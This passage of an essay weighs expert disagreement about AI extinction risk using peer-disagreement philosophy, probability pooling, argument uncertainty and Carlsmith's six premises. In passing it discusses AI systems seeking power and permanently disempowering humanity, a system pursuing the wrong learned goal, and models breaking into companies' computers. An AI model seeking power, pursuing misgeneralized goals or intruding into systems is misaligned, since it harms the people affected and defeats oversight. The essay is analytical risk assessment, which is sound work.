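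The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He looked at how health warnings that had reached the American public between 1948 and 1971 turned out. Most of them came from a collection made in the 1970s, too early for anyone to choose cases by how they ended decades later. Mazur found many true warnings and many false alarms. But his cases were hazards like food additives and pesticides, and there seems to be no similar count for warnings of human extinction.

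A count of how often experts' warnings of extinction came true would be biased, because only surviving civilizations could make it. Suppose 1,000 civilizations each develop a technology with a 1% chance of destroying them, and another 1,000 develop one with a 90% chance. About 990 of the first group and 100 of the second would survive, and historians in all of them could truthfully write that those who predicted extinction were wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much a civilization can infer from its own survival, but a record without extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than a record of a thousand flights without a crash, since people would be left to record a crash.

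Skeptics have better evidence in the absence of disasters that people would have survived to record. No technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity, although people have built many powerful ones and handled some of them badly. If new technologies often came close to ending the world, we would expect some disasters of that size by now. This record is a good reason to doubt alarms about a new pesticide or power plant, but a weaker reason to doubt alarms about AI that can outdo people at nearly everything, because no such technology has existed before.

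## How should an expert respond when equally informed people disagree?

Neither history nor forecasting records show which side is right about AI. An expert who puts the risk at 20% therefore has to decide how to respond to someone who has studied the same arguments and puts it at 0.1%. Philosophers have debated such disagreements for decades, mostly using examples with lower stakes.

### Splitting the bill

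The best-known example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. One of them works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and each has been right in about half of their disagreements. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

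The diner might object that he has done the sum and the answer is $43, so his friend must be wrong. But she could say the same about $45. Christensen concludes that people should judge who has probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. They can consider who has been more accurate in the past, who is tired or who used a calculator. This position, called conciliationism, holds that disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as likely to be right as oneself, is a reason to move toward that person's opinion.

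If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the diner could ignore her. He would have checked the answer against the total, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hadn't.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, which he calls the equal weight view. Suppose two friends are equally good at judging close horse races and disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure that she was right, she could be 70% sure every time they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times. Elga considers it absurd that she would then conclude she was the better judge without ever having learned the result of a race.

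An expert who considers a peer's conflicting estimate just as reasonable as her own has no reason to act on hers instead. Christensen imagines two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same research. One thinks it 65% likely that theory A explains the symptoms, and the other thinks it only 35% likely. If A is true, the patient's best chance is an excruciating treatment. The first doctor can't very well say that his colleague's estimate has just as much support as his own and then order the treatment because of his own estimate. Similarly, someone who calls 20% and 0.12% equally reasonable estimates of AI risk has no reason to plan around 20%.

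### Why the evidence might still count

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, agrees about the horse race but rejects the equal weight view. He imagines two people who study the same evidence, which in fact makes a hypothesis 20% likely. One reads it correctly and says 20%, and the other misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the person who was right has to move as far as the person who was wrong. In his next example, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other says 90%. According to the equal weight view, once they meet and settle on 80%, it is reasonable for them to believe that figure, even though they have only averaged two mistakes.

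Kelly proposes weighing the original evidence and other people's opinions according to how strong each is. If a mathematician finds a valid proof but every colleague she shows it to rejects it, she should become less confident in it. But one colleague's rejection shouldn't cancel out evidence as strong as a proof. As more people independently reach the same verdict, their opinions should count for more relative to the original evidence.

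The steadfast view is that people may sometimes keep their opinions when their peers disagree. Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, argues that any philosopher with firm views must accept this, because equally qualified philosophers reject each of those views. Some steadfast philosophers think people may give their own judgement extra weight because it is theirs. Elga's horse race is a good argument against that. It is a weaker argument against Kelly, who thinks only that someone who has read the evidence correctly may have reason to change her opinion less, not that anyone should favor herself in every disagreement.

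Kelly's view is hard to use, though, because people who disagree about AI also disagree about who has read the evidence correctly. He acknowledges that dogmatism can feel just like good judgement. His view may therefore be true without helping either side decide whether to stand firm. It also offers less support for standing firm about AI than about mathematics, because nobody has anything like a proof that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe, and his view gives more weight to what other competent people think when the direct evidence is weak.

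### Should conciliationists give up conciliationism?

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does has to become less sure of it. Suppose a philosopher is 90% confident in the view and meets a peer who is 10% confident. She should drop to 50% by her own rule, which leaves her unsure of the rule itself.

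Elga later replied that any rule for handling disagreement has to make an exception for itself, because a rule that could tell people to abandon it would give inconsistent advice. That is coherent, but it looks suspiciously convenient to people who aren't already conciliationists. Another reply is that Weatherson's argument shows only that people shouldn't be confident in the equal weight view, which could still be true. Christensen seems comfortable with something like this. He told the philosophy interview site 3:16am that he is less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent philosophers in his field endorsed it, but probably "a bit more confident" than conciliationism says he should be.

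This objection gives AI experts little reason to ignore one another, because an expert who is only half convinced that she should move toward her critics' views is equally unsure that she should keep her own.

### Are the two sides peers?

Critics complain that the equal weight view would leave people with no opinions on controversial subjects. Elga answers with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have already discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Ann therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer, which in Elga's sense means someone she thinks is as likely as she is to be right if they disagree.

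Ann could instead treat all these questions as a single dispute and set aside her opinions on every one, which seems fairer. Elga replies that she would then have too little of her moral outlook left to hold any definite opinion of Beth's judgement.

Many people reason about AI the way Ann does. A concerned expert may think LeCun is wrong about how gradually AI will advance and how easily engineers can prevent break-outs, and so expect him to be wrong about extinction. LeCun can reject that expert's opinion in the same way. If both are entitled to do this, their disagreement gives neither of them much reason to change their view.

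But experts on AI have more in common than Ann and Beth. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups thought AI would very probably outdo people at most mental work by 2100, and each could explain most of the other's arguments. Elga accepts that people who share most of their outlook, and disagree only about a few linked questions, should give each other's opinions significant weight. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the groups differed most deeply in their general beliefs about how the world changes, which makes the comparison with Ann and Beth fairer. But a skeptic and a concerned expert could set aside everything they dispute about AI and still have plenty of evidence for judging each other, such as how well each has forecast other things and how carefully each handles facts.

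An expert can also lower her opinion of someone during an argument. Kelly describes a student who considers a classmate a peer after their first seminar. Over the term, the classmate relies on flimsy arguments and answers objections badly, and the student may reasonably decide that they aren't peers. But the student's reason has to be that the arguments really were bad. A concerned expert can think less of a skeptic who keeps repeating an objection without addressing the standard reply, and a skeptic can think less of someone who predicts extinction but can't say how it would happen. Neither should do so just because the other's probability estimate seems wrong.

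LeCun and Yampolskiy probably find each other's estimates about as ridiculous as a $450 share of the bill. Elga allows that a friend's answer may be so absurd that the friend probably made the mistake. But if she finds your answer equally absurd, and each of you was right in about half of your past disagreements of that kind, neither of you is more likely to be right. A closer match to the $450 answer would be a mistake both sides could recognize, such as giving a higher chance of extinction by 2030 than by 2100.

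Philosophers often define peers as people with exactly the same evidence and equal ability to assess it, and by that definition hardly anyone in the debate about AI risk has a peer. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, presents the argument that anyone who disagrees with an acknowledged peer can't rationally keep her belief, and objects that a good peer is hard to find. This objection doesn't help either side much, because someone who isn't your peer may be better placed to judge than you are. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens an online discussion of peer disagreement, notes that people who keep their beliefs despite disagreement too often claim that they have private evidence or that everyone else is systematically misled. People do this about AI when they attribute all skepticism to ignorance or all concern to groupthink.

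### How modest should an expert be?

In 2017 two writers with ties to effective altruism argued publicly about how far people should defer to expert opinion. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, argued in an essay that people should virtually always believe whatever the balance of expert opinion supports, and give their own conviction no more weight than any other single peer's.

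In Lewis's main example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only that they are equally good at identifying trees would say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, the outsider's estimates would be more accurate than Adam's or Beatrice's. If Adam started from 60% and then adjusted upward because the shape of the leaves convinces him, he would be counting the leaves twice, since his 80% already takes them into account.

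Lewis is especially critical of people who think a single simple argument refutes the experts. Students learn in their first economics course that a minimum wage must reduce employment, but leading economists are divided about it. Those economists have all taken that course, so some of them must know something else that matters. The same applies to simple arguments about AI. Safety researchers have already heard that AI is safe because people can always unplug it, and LeCun has already heard that the tendency of almost any goal to favor resisting shutdown proves disaster is coming.

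Lewis thinks people who believe they have a new and decisive argument should show it to the experts and see how much the experts change their minds. The 2023 collaboration came close to such a test, and neither side changed the other's views much. By Lewis's standard, both sides' arguments were less powerful than each side had thought. But the test was harsh, because many participants had known those arguments for years.

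Yudkowsky attacked this kind of deference in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, discusses economics bloggers who thought the Bank of Japan was making an expensive mistake. One could reply that the bank's economists must have had good reasons the bloggers had missed. Yudkowsky calls this type of argument "modest epistemology" and thinks people should instead look at the particular case, including whether the bank's officials had much incentive to get it right.

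Yudkowsky also tries to show that consistent modesty leads to absurd conclusions. Most people believe in God, so a modest atheist has already used her own judgement to decide whose opinions count. Dreamers usually don't know they are dreaming, and people spend about a third of their lives asleep. If you could consider only that you seem to be awake, and not the details that distinguish waking from dreaming, you would have to put the chance that you are asleep now at about one in three. He thinks people may likewise consider the details of how they reason, instead of just grouping themselves with everyone who thinks they reason well.

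Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on how to avoid the sunk cost fallacy, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise one, and the lesson failed miserably. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he calls both modesty and immodesty "bad heuristics", because people who try to correct for one easily end up with too much of the other.

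Lewis admits that modest people still have to judge which experts to defer to. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it could. Anyone who wanted to defer to the experts had to understand the question well enough to ask the physicists. It is even less clear whom to ask about AI, and superforecasters, AI researchers and safety leaders would give very different answers. Yudkowsky is right that deferring to experts still requires choosing among them. But Lewis is also right that choosing the experts oneself is no reason to prefer one's own estimate to theirs, because someone can see that physicists know more than explosives specialists without being a better physicist than they are.

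Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperforming others. Something like this happens on ordinary forecasting questions, where the median of many forecasts usually beats most of the individual forecasters. This advantage depends on people making different mistakes. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 people's guesses has about a tenth of one person's typical error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average has more than half of one person's typical error, and averaging 100 people helps about as much as averaging three independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for experts on AI risk, but many forecasters made the same mistake of underestimating AI's progress.

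Kelly borrows an example of shared error from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Kelly argues that if the students took over their teachers' views, the number who agree is weak evidence that they are right. The same could be true of thousands of answers to a survey of AI researchers.

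Lewis suggests reducing this problem by keeping two estimates, one based on your own study of the question and one that also allows for everyone else's opinion. It is better to report the first, because if everyone reports the second, the same opinions get counted repeatedly. Hinton is one of the few experts to have given both. His own assessment is above 50%, according to If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, but he has said that allowing for less worried colleagues brings him to between 10% and 20%. Someone who averaged his lower figure with LeCun's would count the skeptics twice.

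### Where is the middle?

Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 0.12%, the two groups' medians at the end of the 2023 collaboration. If they accept that they are peers and agree to adopt the arithmetic mean of their estimates, both would move to about 10%. The concerned expert would halve her estimate, and the skeptic would multiply his by more than 80.

They could also average their odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 0.12% chance is odds of about 1 to 832. The geometric mean of 4 and 832 is the square root of 4 × 832, or about 58, so the pooled odds are 1 to 58, a probability of about 1.7%. Each expert's odds then change by a factor of about 14. (It's better to use odds than probabilities here. The geometric means of their probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe are 1.5% and 89%, which don't add up to 100%.)

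| Method | Result | Makes most sense if |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | one of them is right and nobody can tell which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | both are rough readings of the same evidence, each wrong by some factor |

If a government minister thinks the concerned expert's 20% and the skeptic's 0.12% each have a 50% chance of being the right estimate, the laws of probability imply that she should use their arithmetic mean. The low estimate then has almost no influence on the result, which is also a drawback of using the mean of a survey.

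The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness. If the skeptic said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the pooled estimate would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%, and people often have little idea which of two such small numbers they mean. One advantage is that it gives the same result whether the experts pool their estimates before or after they learn something new. Suppose they hear news that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The concerned expert would go to 71% and the skeptic to 1.2%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15% either way, while the arithmetic mean gives 53% if they pool before the news and 36% if they pool after.

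Defenders of the arithmetic mean can answer that the news should also change how much the minister trusts each expert. The concerned expert thought such news more likely than the skeptic did, so her estimate now deserves more than half the weight. With that adjustment, the minister gets 53% in either order.

Forecasting research gives some support to the geometric approach. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a method based on averaging the logarithms of the odds beat the simple average on geopolitical questions. But those questions had answers within months, and nobody can run the same comparison on extinction.

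Both methods give a result between the two estimates, which can be wrong if the experts have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, each sees separate evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Together they have more evidence than either had alone, so they should be at about 84%. This could apply to a virologist and a machine learning researcher who each know things the other doesn't. It applies less to the participants in the 2023 collaboration, who had spent eight weeks sharing their arguments.

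Kelly and Elga don't give experts a single method for revising their estimates. Kelly illustrates the equal weight view with an arithmetic mean: an agnostic who gives a 50% probability that God exists and an atheist who gives 10% both move to 30%. Elga says his view isn't generally the same as simple averaging. He asks how likely each person would have seemed to be right before anyone thought through the disputed question, and that probability needn't be 50%.

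The 2023 participants mainly disagreed about whether survival or disaster is the default. That is closer to a choice between two views of the world than to two rough measurements of the same quantity, which favors the arithmetic mean. Giving both views equal weight produces the 10%, but someone who thought the concerned view had only a 10% chance of being right would get 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or about 2%.

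Whichever method they choose, if two experts regard each other as peers, the skeptic's estimate should rise at least tenfold and the concerned expert's should fall by at least half. The actual participants changed their estimates much less, so either they didn't regard each other as peers or they didn't think peers should converge on a middle estimate.

### Is the disagreement itself a warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares instead take the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. They argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave. They suggest that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have said a nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, whereas two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for modern AI are alarmed and the third is dismissive. In most fields such immaturity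 is reassuring, because people who don't understand nuclear physics, for example, can't build a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists who could grow ever bigger bombs while still arguing about what made them explode.

Engineers have no reliable way to check what aims their training has produced, so AI does look immature in the respect that matters most here. But the amount of disagreement is weaker evidence of that immaturity than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. P(doom) also depends on what governments, companies and criminals will do, and experts in mature fields often disagree about such questions. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also uneven, because its scientists had seen a bomb explode by the end of the project, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. Physicists in early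 1939 are a closer match. They disagreed about whether a chain reaction was possible, and an experiment settled the matter within months.

If the field is immature, very low estimates of the risk are hard to defend. To assure people confidently that nothing will go wrong, AI developers would need the kind of understanding that let physicists calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they don't have it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is right that disagreement among experts is not evidence that things are fine.

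Very high estimates face the same difficulty, because people who don't know how these systems work can't be sure that every attempt to control them will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that one can sometimes predict an outcome without understanding the details. For example, an alchemist who promises a king immortality is likely to poison him. Beginners usually fail, which supports the prediction that the first attempts to control a superintelligence will go wrong, but it takes further argument to conclude that everyone will die. A skeptic could add that alchemists also never made gold, so AI companies may never make superintelligence. That comparison is getting weaker, since AI companies, unlike the alchemists, keep producing much of what they promise.

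Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves and to treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought. This is good advice for anyone who hasn't yet studied the arguments, but it doesn't help an expert who has studied them for years, found them convincing, and then met someone equally careful who wasn't convinced.

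## How should an expert allow for a flaw in the argument itself?

A colleague's disagreement may mean that an argument contains a mistake, but an argument can be wrong even when everyone who has checked it agrees. An expert who calculates a risk therefore has to allow for mistakes that nobody has found. Argument uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is mistaken.

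Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Suppose a safety report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. No argument can fully include the chance that it is itself mistaken, so the reader has to add it:

chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

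If the reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk from a flawed argument is one in a million. The risk if the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

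Allowing for a hidden mistake raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, even if the mistake is just as likely to have made the estimate too high as too low, because there is hardly any room below it. Ord and colleagues point out that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. A small chance of error makes little difference to a figure like 10%.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody knows what share of scientific arguments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues collected rough indications. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Studies of hospital drug charts implied that 1–2% of doses were wrong, although lives depended on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical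 results contained errors.

These figures don't directly measure the chance that a conclusion is wrong. Most of the errors in the two journals were rounding or copying mistakes, which seldom change whether an experiment is judged safe. But a paper can also be badly wrong without anyone retracting it.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. Ord and colleagues blame the unexpectedly large explosion in the Castle Bravo nuclear test on a model that was too narrow. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

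Estimates of AI risk involve so little arithmetic that calculation is their least likely source of error. Suppose an expert thinks an argument's theory, perhaps about how machines acquire goals, has an 80% chance of being adequate. If the theory is adequate, she gives the argument's model of the future a 75% chance of being adequate too. She gives its arithmetic a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.99, or about 59%, which leaves roughly a 40% chance of a flaw.

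### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues wrote their paper as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was preparing to run the Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An older American collider had raised a similar fear, that it would produce "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. In that collider's safety report, an analysis with about thirty steps put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

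The American safety case did contain a mistake. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be here to notice if one had destroyed it. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake did not overturn the reassuring conclusion.

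For the new collider, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments, each of which would matter only if the ones before it failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they lasted, they could be dangerous only if they quickly shed their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't do. If they did shed it, such black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from such black holes.

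Ord and colleagues admired this structure but didn't think it was enough. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a further argument, and wanted people from outside physics to help assess the risk.

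Physicists were much more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord and his co-authors worked. He may not have been answering them, but by their formula nobody should treat such a figure as the actual risk. Even if the chance of a flaw is one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a trillion, flaws alone add 10⁻²⁴ to the risk, which is ten quadrillion times 10⁻⁴⁰.

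The physicists have a better reply, which is that the 0.15% may be too high. A flaw in the report would be fatal only if the collider created black holes that lasted and grew fast. A mistake in the proof that this can't happen is little reason to think it will. An expert could therefore reasonably put the chance well below 0.15%, as long as she explained why. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that was almost certain to happen whether the risk was zero or one in a million.

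### A dismissal and an alarm

Suppose a skeptic has an argument that puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million. He grants a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and thinks the risk would be 5% if it were:

0.99 × 0.0001% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.05%

This is some 500 times the figure he started with. Now suppose a concerned expert has an argument that puts the risk at 95%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that it is flawed, and that the risk would also be 5% in that case:

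0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%

She still has reason for alarm, but the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe has risen from 5% to 41%.

One expert doubted her argument forty times as much as the other doubted his. The fallback estimate, the risk they would accept if their arguments failed, could be higher or lower than 5%.

| Chance of a flaw | Fallback estimate | Skeptic's total | Concerned expert's total |
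|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 94% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 94% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 94% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 57% |
| 40% | 5% | 2% | 59% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 69% |

The skeptic's total depends almost entirely on the fallback estimate and the chance of a flaw, so it hardly matters whether his original argument gave one in a million or one in a trillion. The concerned expert's total depends mostly on how likely her argument is to be sound. Even with a fallback estimate of zero, a 40% chance of a flaw leaves her total at 57%, so a critic who wants to bring it much lower needs better reasons to doubt her argument.

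People sometimes reply that their estimate already allows for being wrong. If it does, adding the correction again would count the same doubt twice. But they can check how much doubt they have allowed for by running the formula backwards. With a fallback of 5%, LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% allows for at most a 0.2% chance that his reasons are flawed. With the same fallback, Yampolskiy's 99.999999% allows for a chance of about one in 95 million.

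### Where the fallback comes from

There is no strong reason to use exactly 5% in these sums. It happens to match the median answer of AI researchers in 2023, but many of them presumably had the same arguments in mind, so a flaw in the arguments would weaken their answers too. The record of past technologies suggests a lower figure, while the other routes to disaster suggest a higher one, because people could still use AI to make weapons even if no AI ever sought power.

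In *The nontrivial probability gambit*, Thorstad (2025) thinks dramatic claims about the long-term future should usually start with a tiny probability. He objects that people defend these claims by saying that they surely deserve at least a 1% chance. As a counterexample, he invents the hypothesis that future people will all spend their lives in captivity, listening to Christmas carols that never stop. This hypothesis doesn't deserve a 1% chance just because nobody has refuted it. Countless such claims are possible, and most must be extremely improbable because they can't all be true together. Someone who wants to give one of them a substantial probability should therefore argue for it.

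Thorstad was mainly attacking the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of his targets, replied that the carols are not remotely as credible as that claim. He also said that he had used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works.

Thorstad is right that a claim doesn't deserve a 1% probability just because no one has refuted it. But whether the probability of an AI catastrophe should start near zero depends on how narrowly someone describes the catastrophe. A story in which one particular system takes over in 2041 with the help of a hired laboratory is one of countless possible stories, so it deserves a tiny probability. The claim that people somehow lose control of machines smarter than they are covers many stories, and the alternative, that people keep control of such machines for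 good, is also a strong claim. The fallback estimate therefore depends on whether survival or disaster is the default, a disagreement that eight weeks of discussion in 2023 failed to settle.

To use the formula, each expert must at least say what she would believe without her favorite argument. A concerned expert can imagine reading a convincing refutation of her argument and ask how worried she would still be about companies racing to build superintelligence. A skeptic can imagine learning that his reason for calm was mistaken. If he finds that he would look for another reason to stay calm, his calm never depended on the argument.

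### Carlsmith's six premises

Most arguments about AI risk have several steps, each of which can fail. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks the case for danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070. It gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to do the same, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their answers with Carlsmith's.

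| Premise, if the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that looks attractive but would seek power | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
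| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the rest. Their 40% for the last premise is partly an ethical judgement about how bad a future run by AI would be. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their probabilities to 0.5%.

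Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also called the 5% a lower bound, because AI could seize power without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, which was still well within the range he had described. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first premise nearly certain, but keeps his estimates for the others, would get about 8%.

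Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals. But money would help him achieve most of his own, and he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, an argument has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

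Concerned experts often point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. One system, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that such systems were very simple, and that modern language models understand what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

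The bank robbery example exposes a gap in the argument, but the conversation with GPT-4o does little to show that the gap is permanent. A system can describe the right behavior without behaving that way, and the models that broke into companies' computers in the summer of 2026 could presumably have explained why people shouldn't do that. Those break-ins also fell far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the danger, which gives a reader reason to raise the chance of a flaw but doesn't supply the fallback estimate. When he reviewed Carlsmith's premises in 2021, he put the risk at 0.00002%. If there is even a 1% chance that he was wrong and Carlsmith's 5% was right, the risk is about 2,500 times his estimate.

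### Too many steps, or too many routes

Some concerned experts think multiplying the probabilities of premises is misleading. Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

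Yudkowsky describes three errors behind multi-stage estimates. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, adds that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own numbers for a three-step version, 85%, 95% and 95%, make catastrophe about 77% likely.

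The first error can be large. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second step becomes 82% likely, and if that happens too, the third becomes 89% likely. The correct probability of all three steps is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%.

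None of this makes multiplication wrong. Carlsmith replied that some events do require several unlikely things, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Soares agreed, but they dispute whether catastrophe or survival is more like that. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates about cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had also criticized, wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. One election is not enough to show that it is. The complaint also doesn't explain every low estimate. Thorstad's 0.00002% came mainly from giving two premises very low probabilities, 0.1% for the third and 0.5% for the fifth, rather than from multiplying moderate ones.

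When the superforecasters directly estimated the chance that all six premises are true, their answer was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. Yudkowsky would predict this gap, but part of it could come from multiplying medians, because the forecaster in the middle on one premise may be far from the middle on another.

People who list many routes to disaster can make the opposite mistake. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the blogger TFD points out that adding up many slightly exaggerated probabilities gives a badly exaggerated total. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a true chance of 0.5%. An expert who finds 0.5% uncomfortably precise and writes 3% for each will get 30% instead of 5%. TFD says people rarely do this sum openly, and more often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and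 leave the listener to imagine a large total.

Concerned experts recognize this danger too. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized a blogger for multiplying five stages to reach a 2.6% risk. To show how arbitrary the choice of stages can be, Harms imagined giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years. Each figure seems cautious, but together they imply a 63% chance of extinction.

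### When the correction stops

The argument in *Probing the Improbable* could contain a mistake as well. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper, supposing that there is a 90% chance they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their original example, the risk would then be

0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million ≈ one in ten million,

which is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

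A critic could doubt this answer too, and then the next one. Suppose the skeptic at 0.05% and the concerned expert at 59% repeatedly assign a 10% chance that their latest correction is wrong, and use 5% as their estimate in that case. After ten rounds, the skeptic would be at 3.3% and the concerned expert at 24%. If they continued, both would end up at 5%, whatever their arguments had been, because they would be counting the same vague worry again each round until it replaced everything they knew about AI.

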